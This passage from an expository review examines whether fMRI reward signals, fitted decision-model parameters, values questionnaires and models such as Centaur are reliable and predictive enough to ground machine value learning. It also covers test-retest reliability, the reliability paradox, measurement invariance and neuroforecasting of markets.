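They then applied the method to white matter, the brain's wiring, which should not respond differently to success and failure, and found the effect there too. The method almost guarantees this, because it picks out each person's largest difference and then tests whether those differences are large. Among 100 independent random numbers with an average of zero, the largest is typically about two and a half standard deviations above zero. When the researchers averaged over the whole dlPFC instead, the effect disappeared.

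Another laboratory could have repeated the 2009 method with a thousand participants and announced a successful replication, but the bigger sample would only have made the false result look more certain. The mistake was exposed by a control, a test in a place where the effect should have been absent.

The vmPFC signal remained after averaging over the whole region, so it is not an illusion of this kind. But people may also pay more attention to foods they want, or find them more familiar, and activity that tracked attention or familiarity would then correlate with value too. Every replication that shows people appealing and unappealing snacks would find the signal again, whether the region was responding to value, attention or familiarity.

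## Whether the measurements are stable across sessions, tasks and cultures

Pictures of appealing snacks consistently raise vmPFC activity across groups of people, but a machine that serves a particular person also needs to know how that person differs from others. A financial assistant, for example, could assume that its client dislikes losses as much as the average person does. This works well if most people are close to the average, but if people vary a lot, the assistant needs to measure this client's dislike of losses. The result should be similar next month unless the client has changed.

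Test-retest reliability is how well a measure ranks the same people in the same order on two occasions. Researchers usually express it as an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance between sessions covers shifts that affect everyone, such as improvement with practice, and some versions of the formula leave it out. The error variance covers changes that differ from person to person, such as when one person's score rises and another's falls. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.4 to 0.6 is fair, 0.6 to 0.75 is good, and anything higher is excellent. For decisions about individuals, a common recommendation is an ICC of at least 0.9.

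### Why an effect that everyone shows may not tell people apart

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slower when the word names a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, note that this effect replicated in every attempt in a project that reran well-known experiments in many laboratories. They argue that tasks like this are often bad at measuring differences between people for the same reason that their effects replicate so well.

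Suppose the mismatch slows people by 80 milliseconds on average, the true slowing has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds across people, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 15. Almost everyone shows the effect, so it is easy to replicate. But if we ignore shifts between sessions, the ICC is only 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. With the same measurement error but a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds in the true slowing, the ICC would be 900 / (900 + 225), or 0.80. The effect would be harder to detect in a small group because people would differ more. Experimenters prefer tasks that affect everyone alike, and those tasks leave little variation between people to measure.

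Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-established tasks twice, three weeks apart. The Stroop effect was fairly reliable, with intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.60 and 0.66 in two samples. A measure of how quickly people can stop an action they have started had ICCs of 0.36 and 0.49, and some effects had ICCs close to zero. The same students also filled in a questionnaire about impulsiveness, which was designed to measure differences between people, and its ICCs were between 0.70 and 0.91.

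Subtracting one condition from another is part of the problem. In one of the tasks, people's reaction times had ICCs of 0.74 in the easy condition and 0.66 in the hard one, but the difference between the two had an ICC of only 0.40. Someone who is quick in one condition is usually quick in the other, so subtracting removes much of the variation between people but not the measurement error. fMRI measures of value are usually differences too, such as the response to a cue for money minus the response to a neutral cue.

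### How well brain responses to reward repeat

*What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments that scanned people doing a task on at least two occasions. The 77 experiments that reported all their intraclass correlations (ICCs), a measure of test-retest reliability, had an average ICC of 0.397. The other 13 reported only ICCs above some threshold, and averaged 0.705.

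Elliott and colleagues also analysed newer scans of 45 people in one study and 20 in another, covering 11 common tasks. Each task activated its target region in the group as a whole, but the ICCs for those regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. The scanners were not the cause, because measurements of cortical thickness in the same people had ICCs above 0.9. They caution against strong conclusions about any single task, since the samples were small. In the combined experiments, regions below the cortex were less reliable than the cortex itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the ventral striatum, one of those regions.

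Results for reward tasks are mixed. Carruzzo, Kaliuzhna and colleagues (2024), in *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia*, scanned 67 patients and 55 healthy people twice, about three months apart, while they tried to win money. The ventral striatum responded less in patients, by a similar amount at hospitals in Geneva and Berlin. For individuals, the ICCs on the two sides of the brain were 0.56 and 0.65 in healthy people but 0.36 and 0.48 in patients. The measure could therefore show a difference between the groups and still be a poor guide to any particular patient.

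Better analysis improves reliability only to a point. *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024) analysed a similar task in 240 ways in three samples of 60 to 119 people. The best median ICCs were between 0.43 and 0.55. One of the most effective changes was to compare the response to a money cue with unmodelled periods of the scan instead of the response to a neutral cue. This makes the result more repeatable but less informative about value, because the comparison no longer separates the prospect of money from seeing a cue and getting ready to respond.

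### Noise or real change

A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that people changed between sessions. Researchers can separate the two by splitting one session's trials in half and checking whether the halves agree. *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) recommends such methods for states that fluctuate, because test-retest reliability assumes the true score stays the same.

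Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people about twice a week and collected 44 usable sessions. In each session, the participants did two reward tasks and rated their mood and alertness. Partway through, they listened to music and thought about a happy memory. The intraclass correlations for the reward response ranged from 0.07 to 0.15 in one task and from near zero to 0.36 in the other. In the first task, however, ventral striatum responses in one half of the trials correlated at 0.61 with responses in the other half, so the scans measured something consistent within a session that changed between sessions.

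Mood and alertness explained roughly 10% to 20% of the changes within each person, and 31% at most. Responses to the prospect of money also tended to be slightly larger after the happy memory, but not significantly so across the group. Four participants are too few to estimate precisely how much people in general differ from one another, so the exact ICCs matter less than the evidence that the response changes with a person's state.

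Learning can also change the signal. Chase, Fournier and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability*, scanned 37 people twice, a week apart, during a guessing game. In the first session, the ventral striatum responded to reward prediction errors when the outcome appeared. In the second, that response was weaker, and the region responded instead to the arrow that announced a possible win. The ICCs were very low, but standard theories of reward learning predict that the signal will move from a reward to whatever reliably predicts it. People whose response to the arrow grew more also tended to show a larger drop in their response to the outcome.

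For value learning, a signal that changes for good reasons is better than noise, but it still doesn't measure a lasting value. A machine that scanned someone after a bad night might conclude that the person cares little about money. The same signal could help a machine estimate how the person felt when scanned, if it had other evidence about what they wanted in the long run.

Choices may be more stable than the brain activity that accompanies them. In *Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging*, McDermott, Kirlic and colleagues (2021) had 30 people decide how much risk of seeing and hearing something unpleasant they would accept for a few cents. When the participants repeated the task two or three weeks later, their choices had intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) of at least 0.77, while the most reliable brain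 responses had ICCs between 0.51 and 0.69. A machine learning how a person trades money against unpleasantness would do better to use the person's choices, which are also much cheaper to collect than brain scans.

### What unreliability costs

Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker. If two measures have reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

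If a brain response has a reliability of 0.4, a values questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or 0.28. One measure then accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other, instead of 25%. A study needs about 29 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but nearly 100 to detect one of 0.28.

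The sample size needed rises quickly as the true correlation gets smaller. Mattoni and colleagues calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between a brain measure and a behavioural measure with a reliability of 0.8 takes 361 people if the brain measure's reliability is 0.3, and 1,087 if it is 0.1. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) points out that unreliability also shrinks differences between groups, although some researchers have suggested that it does not matter when comparing them.

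A large sample can overcome this problem when the aim is to establish a general relationship, but it does not make one person's score any more accurate. If someone scores 10 points above average on a measure with a reliability of 0.4, the best estimate of their true score is only 4 points above average. If scores follow a bell curve, such a measure puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a reliability of 0.8, the figure is about 85%.

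Even very reliable brain measures may be only weakly related to a person's psychological traits. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used data from about 50,000 people to study how brain measures correlate with traits such as cognitive ability. In their main sample, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new people was 0.16. With 25 people, roughly the size of a typical brain imaging study, chance alone could move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. They concluded that reproducible findings of this kind require thousands of people.

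Unreliable measurement does not explain most of this weakness. The measures of cortical thickness and cognitive ability both had reliabilities of at least 0.9, yet the correlations between them were still tiny. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining signals from many parts of the brain can do better than tests of single features. Marek and colleagues also found stronger results with such models, so not every method necessarily needs thousands of people. But none of these traits was a value such as fairness or loyalty, and there is no obvious reason to expect a value to be easier to find than cognitive ability.

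### What longer scanning improves

Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, tested how scan length affects predictions of people's traits from the connections between brain regions. With 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, predicted and actual scores for cognitive ability correlated at 0.33. Extending the scans to 58 minutes raised the correlation to 0.40, while keeping them at 14 minutes but scanning 700 people raised it to 0.45. Adding people helped more than lengthening scans, but recruiting people also costs money. Across nine datasets, scans of about 30 minutes were the most cost-effective on average.

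Long scans are especially good at showing where activity occurs in an individual brain. In *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people*, Michon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected a total of about 12 hours of scans from two people who did 22 tasks. Activity patterns across the brain were more similar between two scans of the same person than between the two people, even after allowing for differences in anatomy. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* (2026) found that maps of activity in part of the prefrontal cortex were reliable for most tasks when each half of the data contained 30 minutes of scanning. Such maps could help a machine find the right spot in a user's brain, but the strength of the response there may not be stable even if the map is.

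Adding trials to a session cannot average out a bad mood that lasts the whole session. In Mattoni and colleagues' data, the agreement between halves of a session stopped improving after about 25 reward trials. The remedy is to scan people on more days. If each person's response varies randomly around a stable personal average, a measure with a reliability of 0.4 needs six sessions to reach 0.8, and one with a reliability of 0.1 needs 36. Marek and colleagues put the price of scanning at about $1,000 per hour, so 36 one-hour sessions would cost about $36,000 per user.

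Behavioural tasks are easier to improve. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* (2024) shows, with data from more than 250 people, how reliability rises with the number of trials, and finds that some measures may need more than one session. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) describes redesigned versions of tasks like Stroop that gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials. Part of the reliability paradox therefore comes from the design of existing tasks, and researchers can fix that part by designing new ones.

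### Whether fitted parameters describe a person

A machine that uses a behavioural model needs values for the model's parameters. Two common parameters are the learning rate and loss aversion. Researchers estimate them by fitting the model to a person's choices, which means finding the values that make those choices most probable.

The learning rate is how far a person moves their expectation after a surprise. If someone expects 4 points from a slot machine and gets 10, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the expectation to 7, and a rate of 0.1 raises it to 4.6. Loss aversion is how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. In a simple model, a person whose loss aversion is 2 accepts a 50/50 bet only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss.

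Before fitting a model to real people, researchers can check whether the task is capable of revealing its parameters. This check, called parameter recovery, has four steps:

1. Choose parameter values for a set of simulated people.
2. Have the simulated people do the task, with the same options and number of trials that real participants will get.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices without using the true values.
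4. Compare the fitted values with the true ones.

Suppose every gamble in a task offers a gain five times as large as the loss. Simulated people with loss aversions of 1.5, 2 and 4 would accept nearly all of them, so researchers could not use the fitted values to distinguish these people. They would need to add gambles that some of the simulated people would refuse. Recovery can also show that two parameters are hard to separate. In a short learning task, someone who learns slowly but chooses consistently can look much like someone who learns quickly but chooses more randomly.

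Poor recovery is a good reason to reject a task, but good recovery is weaker evidence in the task's favor because the simulated people are built to follow the model and real people may not follow it. Researchers therefore also need to measure real people more than once.

For *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (2023), Anahit Mkrtchian, Vincent Valton and Jonathan Roiser had fifty people do a gambling task and a learning task twice, two weeks apart. Reliability was excellent for estimates of loss aversion, good for learning rates, and only fair for how strongly people responded to rewards and punishments. These results are much better than those for most brain measures. They suggest that a well-designed gambling task could give a machine a usable estimate of how a person treats losses in that task.

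In a longer study, *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Roey Schurr and colleagues had people repeat seven tasks over 12 weeks and report their mood and daily activities. Many of the fitted parameters changed with practice and with how people felt. As with the reward response in the scanner, some of the apparent unreliability was real change that a richer model could track.

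Parameters carry over less well from one task to another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Maria Eckstein and colleagues gave three learning tasks to 291 people aged 8 to 30, all in one session. Parameters for how randomly people chose carried over to some extent, so someone who chose erratically in one task tended to do so in another. Learning rates showed no evidence of carrying over, and some parameters rose with age in one task and fell with age in another.

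The best learning rate depends on the task. In a slot machine game, it is better to learn quickly from the latest result when the better machine keeps changing, and slowly when the average payouts are fixed but individual results are noisy. A fitted learning rate therefore partly describes the task, and a machine should not use one from a slot machine game to predict how quickly the same person would lose trust in a friend.

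Chan and colleagues' simulations suggested that an imprecise parameter may still be good enough for some purposes. But if the machine is going to decide which risks to take with someone's savings, the parameter's size matters, and an estimate from small laboratory gambles may not apply to a pension.

### Whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in different countries

Questionnaires tend to be more stable over time than brain responses, but stability within one country does not make scores comparable between countries. Measurement invariance is the property of measuring the same thing in the same way in different groups. Suppose that people's answers to a question about tradition follow this rule, apart from random error:

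answer = starting point + slope × how much the person values tradition

Researchers test for invariance in stages. Configural invariance requires the same questions to group together in each country. Metric invariance also requires a given increase in the value to change the answer by the same amount everywhere. Scalar invariance further requires equal intercepts, meaning that the answers start from the same baseline in each country.

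Suppose the slope is 1 in two countries, but the starting point is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because people in the second are more inclined to agree with survey questions. Two people, one from each country, who value tradition equally, at 3, will answer 4 and 5. Researchers could still compare how tradition relates to, say, voting within each country, since the slopes are equal. But if they compared the countries' average answers, they would wrongly conclude that the second country was more traditional.

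Schwartz's questionnaire has partly passed these tests. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) examined a 21-question version that the European Social Survey used in 20 countries. Each question describes a person, and respondents say how similar they are to that person. The data supported seven distinct values instead of the ten in Schwartz's theory, because some neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, were too hard to separate. Metric invariance held across all 20 countries, but scalar invariance held only within smaller sets of them. Researchers could therefore compare how values relate to other attitudes across all the countries, but could not rank all of them by how much their people value security.

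The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, has been less stable across cultures. Burak Doğruyol, Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yilmaz (2019) found the same five groups of questions in data from 30 societies, but how strongly answers tracked the underlying concerns differed between Western, industrialised societies and others. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier (2020) could not establish the five-part structure across 27 countries. In *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues developed a new version using data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who think everyone should get the same often disagree with people who think rewards should match effort. They reported that it worked better across cultures, in tests that allowed small differences between countries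 rather than requiring exact equality.

These problems matter less if a machine uses a questionnaire only as a starting guess about one person than if it has to weigh the values of people from different countries against each other. A machine that used raw answers to decide whose attachment to tradition should count for more could favour whoever was readier to agree with survey questions.

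## Whether the models predict new choices

A stable measurement is useful to a value learner only if it helps predict what people would choose in situations the learner has not seen. A good fit to past choices is weak evidence that a model can do this, because a model with one adjustable number for every choice in a dataset could reproduce them all and still be useless for predicting the next one. Researchers therefore fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest.

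The difficulty of the test depends on which choices researchers hold back from the model. Suppose a financial assistant has learned from a thousand customers' choices among ten savings accounts. It can predict what a new customer will do with the same ten accounts as long as customers resemble one another. To predict how customers will respond to an eleventh account, it needs a rule that connects an account's features, such as its interest rate, with how much people want it. If a customer asks whether to lend money to a brother, the relevant features are different, and the assistant has to identify which parts of the rule still apply.

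Value learning needs all these kinds of prediction, but it depends most on predictions for new settings. A machine that faced only familiar choices could look up what people usually do and would not need to infer what they value.

### How much of the predictable variation a model captures

No model predicts perfectly, because a person who faces the same gamble twice sometimes chooses differently. A model's raw error is therefore hard to interpret. The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed a better measure in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a model captures:

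completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − best achievable error)

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as assuming that people value a lottery ticket at its average payout. Researchers usually estimate the best achievable error by training a flexible machine learning algorithm on many choices.

Suppose researchers predict whether people will accept various gambles and score each prediction by its squared error. A rule that always predicts a 50% chance of acceptance has an error of 0.25. A psychological model has an error of 0.17, and the best algorithm has an error of 0.15. The model's completeness is (0.25 − 0.17) / (0.25 − 0.15), or 80%. Most of its remaining error is noise that no model could remove.

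According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), several studies have found that economic models are nearly complete for the data they examined. But *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* found that completeness differed greatly across three problems: how people value lotteries, how they open a game against an opponent, and how they make up sequences meant to look random. Completeness also varied with the choice of experiments.

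A high score is weak evidence that a model describes human behaviour if the model would fit arbitrary behaviour equally well. Researchers can check this by fitting the model to artificial datasets, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) recommends reporting a model's restrictiveness, meaning how poorly it fits arbitrary data, alongside its completeness.

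With the usual score, researchers also pick the parameter values that best fit the data being scored. A machine cannot do this for a new user. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative score that accounts for all the parameter values a theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of those values predict badly. This seems closer to what a value learner needs when nobody has yet measured, say, its user's loss aversion.

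### Prospect theory and models learned from data

Prospect theory does well when researchers repeat its original questions. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put them to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. The original results recurred for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. By comparison, only about half of psychology papers in general replicate. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, which repeated related work by Kahneman and Tversky, also found that people were more cautious about gains than about losses. It did not support the well-known result that people are more willing to travel to save $5 on a cheap item than on an expensive one. 11% would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 purchase, compared with 7% for a $125 purchase, and the difference was not statistically significant.

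These replications show which options people tend to choose on particular questions. Predicting how often people will accept new gambles is harder, and the best method depends partly on how much data there is. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) explains that psychological theories tend to predict better when data are scarce, because their built-in assumptions make up for some of the missing data. In one competition, 210 pairs of gambles were enough training data for fairly generic machine learning models to outperform the psychological theories.

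Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) collected choices on about 13,000 pairs of gambles for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks to predict the choices and restricted what each network could learn. Some networks had to value every prize by one fixed rule. Others could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, and the least restricted could let a gamble's value depend on the other gamble in the pair. Comparing the networks' accuracy shows how much each restriction worsens the predictions.

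*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) summarises this work's findings. The networks rediscovered prospect theory's S-shaped value curve, in which each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. They also captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed, and showed that the value people place on a gamble depends on its context. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between networks and theories for more than 2,400 two-player games.

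Context effects complicate value learning because a reward function usually gives an outcome the same value whatever the alternatives. A machine could instead account for these effects in its model of the person's behaviour, but it would then be assuming that the alternatives only distorted the person's choice and did not change what the person wanted.

A large dataset can also have quirks, which a model trained on it will learn. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas and colleagues examined how Peterson's participants chose when one gamble was plainly better, such as a 50% chance of $20 over a 50% chance of $10. The choices were consistently closer to an even split than they should have been. They suspected that online participants had chosen more noisily than laboratory participants. When they added noise to a network trained on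 laboratory data, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on them.

This kind of noise can harm a value learner more than it harms a forecaster. Suppose a third of online choices are random clicks, and the rest follow the Boltzmann formula with β at 1. If one option is worth 2 units more than another, people will pick it about 75% of the time, and a machine that doesn't account for the random clicks will infer a gap of 1.1. If the gap is 6, people will pick the better option about 83% of the time, and the machine will infer a gap of 1.6. It will predict those online choices accurately, but it will estimate that the second preference is about 1.4 times as strong as the first, when it is actually three times as strong.

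Ori Plonsky and colleagues combine a psychological theory with machine learning. The theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people estimate a gamble's average payout and also imagine a few possible outcomes, in a partly biased way. A machine learning algorithm takes BEAST's prediction as one of its inputs and learns when to depart from it. In their 2019 preprint, they report that for one set of gambles, with BEAST as the only psychological input, this hybrid model predicted choices about as well as the average choice of 17 people observed on each gamble.

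In the published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), the hybrid predicted choices better than both neural networks trained on large datasets and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices well in experimental settings it had not been trained on. Including the theory improved the predictions even when there was plenty of data or the theory predicted poorly on its own.

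This is encouraging for Sarma and Hay's proposed use of psychology as a starting guess. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) applies the idea by training a neural network first on artificial choices generated by BEAST and then on real ones, so the human data can correct the theory's mistakes. But BEAST describes how people handle gambles, and its success is not evidence that a list of mammalian drives would help in the same way.

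### Centaur

Centaur is a language model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset covers 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. It contains a transcript of each person's session, with the instructions, what the person saw, each response and any feedback. Training adjusted a small set of added weights to improve the model's predictions of people's responses, but not of the rest of the text.

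Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, then on experiments outside the training data. They scored it by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual response, so lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
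| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's score of 0.44 for new people means that it gave their actual responses a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than those models in all but one experiment. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each specialised model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read a person's earlier choices and adjust to their habits. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit specialised models to each person.

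The new experiments also differed in how closely they resembled the training data. Psych-101 had no games with exactly three slot machines, but it had games with two and with more than three. The specialised model barely beat guessing on the three-machine game, where guessing scores 1.10. Logical reasoning was less like the training data, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such studies from it. Many of the same researchers later used Psych-201, a collection 3.5 times as large as Psych-101, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). They report that Centaur's fine-tuning improved its predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations on average, which is a modest gain.

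Critics have questioned whether the predictions depend on the task. People's successive responses are related, so a model can often predict the next one from the earlier ones alone. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat specialised models even when the text described no psychological task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in four tasks with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted the participants' real answers better than the specialised models did, and Liu and Ding concluded that it did not understand instructions.

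Their test is weaker than it looks because the text still showed the participant's earlier answers, which were not all "J". Anyone guessing the next answer could reasonably infer that this participant was ignoring the instruction. Even so, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science (*Can AI really simulate human thinking?*) that the study had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

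Oh and Gobet's 2026 study answers much of this criticism. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, then tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. But when details of what people saw and were told were also replaced with vague phrases, such as "some points" for a particular score, the models did worse than guessing. Choice history alone was not enough on average, although it was enough in the two tasks where earlier critics had reported this. The drop may overstate how much the models used the details, since a model that only lacked information could have matched guessing by assigning each option equal probability. The strange wording probably made their predictions worse.

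Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Suppose someone plays a slot machine game for 100 rounds and switches machines once. A rule that predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch. Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game in which the better machine changed halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Unlike people, it also didn't explore more when it had more rounds left.

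Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in that second game. The two teams measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. Namazova and colleagues also used a simple learning model, rather than a group of people, as their benchmark for the game with the changing machines. But the distinction between predicting and generating choices matters for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because each of its actions affects the situation it faces next.

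Other critics deny that Centaur models the mind. In a critique titled *Centaur*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that it lacks the basic limits of human thinking. In a memory test, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a reposted news story from *Science*. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add that a theory of memory should rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one, so it is not very "restrictive", as the completeness literature uses the term. In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur always does the same task, continuing a story about a participant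 in an experiment, rather than 160 different ones.

Oh and Gobet accept that models like Centaur are not theories of cognition. They suggest using them to estimate the lowest achievable error, which is needed to calculate completeness. Binz and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts. Another language model generated the rule that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted choices much better than this rule. The choices that only Centaur predicted correctly showed that people sometimes follow the better expert even without a tie. A revised rule that weighed both considerations together predicted choices as well as Centaur.

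Centaur's lack of a theory seriously limits its use in value learning. Prospect theory describes how the value a person places on possible outcomes leads to a choice, so a machine can try to infer that value from the choice. Centaur gives only the probability of each response, and no part of it is labelled as a want or a mistake. It cannot serve as a behavioural model for value learning, but it could help researchers find a better one, as in the product experiment.

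Oh and Gobet's 2026 work also shows that such models are far from coping with new settings. On familiar experiments, their models scored similarly, and one with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On 18 new experiments, scores varied much more, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best ordinary language model in the study. Oh and Gobet conclude that estimates from these models are trustworthy for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101 but unvalidated elsewhere.

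Facts about the individual also don't seem to improve the models' predictions much. In the Psych-201 study, researchers gave language models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results. This changed the accuracy of predictions by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The transcripts also contained the person's earlier choices, which may already have revealed most of the relevant information. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a person's profile is enough to predict what they will do.

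The same study found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting human behaviour, and that this effect is larger in newer models. The researchers suggest that this training replaces human biases with correct answers. A company that used its own chatbot to simulate human raters might therefore get simulated raters that make too few human mistakes.

### Forecasting markets from brain activity

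Researchers have had some success with a different kind of prediction, scanning the brains of a few dozen people to forecast what a whole market will do. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists earlier forecasts for music, advertisements, small loans, news summaries and videos.

Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people as they decided whether to support 36 documentary films that were raising money on Kickstarter. Each person had $5 to spend, and one of their decisions, picked at random, was carried out. Half of the films later reached their funding goals. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, helped forecast which ones, but the participants' own choices did not. The pattern recurred with 32 more people and another set of 36 projects. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC,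 predicted what each participant would choose but not which projects would be funded.

It seems odd that brain activity could forecast a market better than the choices it leads to. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain it by dividing the value of an option into two parts:

value to a person = part shared with other people + part peculiar to that person

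According to one proposal, the accumbens mostly reflects an early emotional reaction, which people tend to share. The medial prefrontal cortex then brings in the person's memories and circumstances, and the final choice depends on both. Averaging over 30 people cancels out some of their individual differences, but not what they have in common. If they are all students in their twenties, for example, their average choice will still reflect students' tastes.

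Genevsky and colleagues reused brain scans from the crowdfunding study and from a study of online videos, then asked 2,956 people online to choose among the same film projects and 992 to choose among the same videos. Activity in the two brain regions explained 25% of the variation in how popular the projects were online, while the laboratory participants' choices explained 10%. For the videos, the figures were 22% and 0.5%.

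Brain activity also had a larger advantage over laboratory choices when the two groups of people differed more. Among the quarter of internet users whose demographics were most like those of the crowdfunding participants, brain activity explained 21% of the variation and laboratory choices explained 19%. Among the least similar quarter, brain activity explained 23% and choices only 8%. Scanning 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough.

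That sample size can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the forecasts are about projects, and there were only 36. In the crowdfunding experiment, an increase of one standard deviation in accumbens activity went with an increase of 0.66 in popularity, with a range of uncertainty from about 0.24 to 1.09. Scanning more people would not narrow that range much. The internet users' preferences were also only weakly correlated with results in the real markets (0.12 and 0.24), so forecasting those preferences is not quite the same as forecasting the markets.

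Researchers have also sometimes found the signal in different brain regions. Genevsky and colleagues' 2017 paper cites one study that used activity in the accumbens to forecast song downloads and another that used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to forecast calls to a health helpline. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* describes the song study as finding a relationship in both regions. If researchers could choose the region after seeing the results, some forecasts would succeed by chance. The replication in the crowdfunding study is reassuring because the researchers had predicted the accumbens result.

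If Genevsky and colleagues' explanation is right, the most useful brain region depends on what the machine is for. Accumbens activity could inform a first guess about what people in general find attractive, but it would be less useful to a machine serving one person. The prefrontal signal that Donoso wants to use in training might suit that machine better, although it is hard to measure reliably in an individual.

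### From small stakes to important decisions

Nearly all these tests involve small gambles, games or purchases. Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on moral choices, using data from an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Centaur predicted people's answers more consistently than smaller models or models without its training, but the participants didn't have to live with the consequences. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home has to weigh guilt, money, affection and old promises. Correctly predicting $5 contributions is weak evidence that a model could predict that decision, and even a correct prediction would not show whether the decision reflected the person's values or a mistake.

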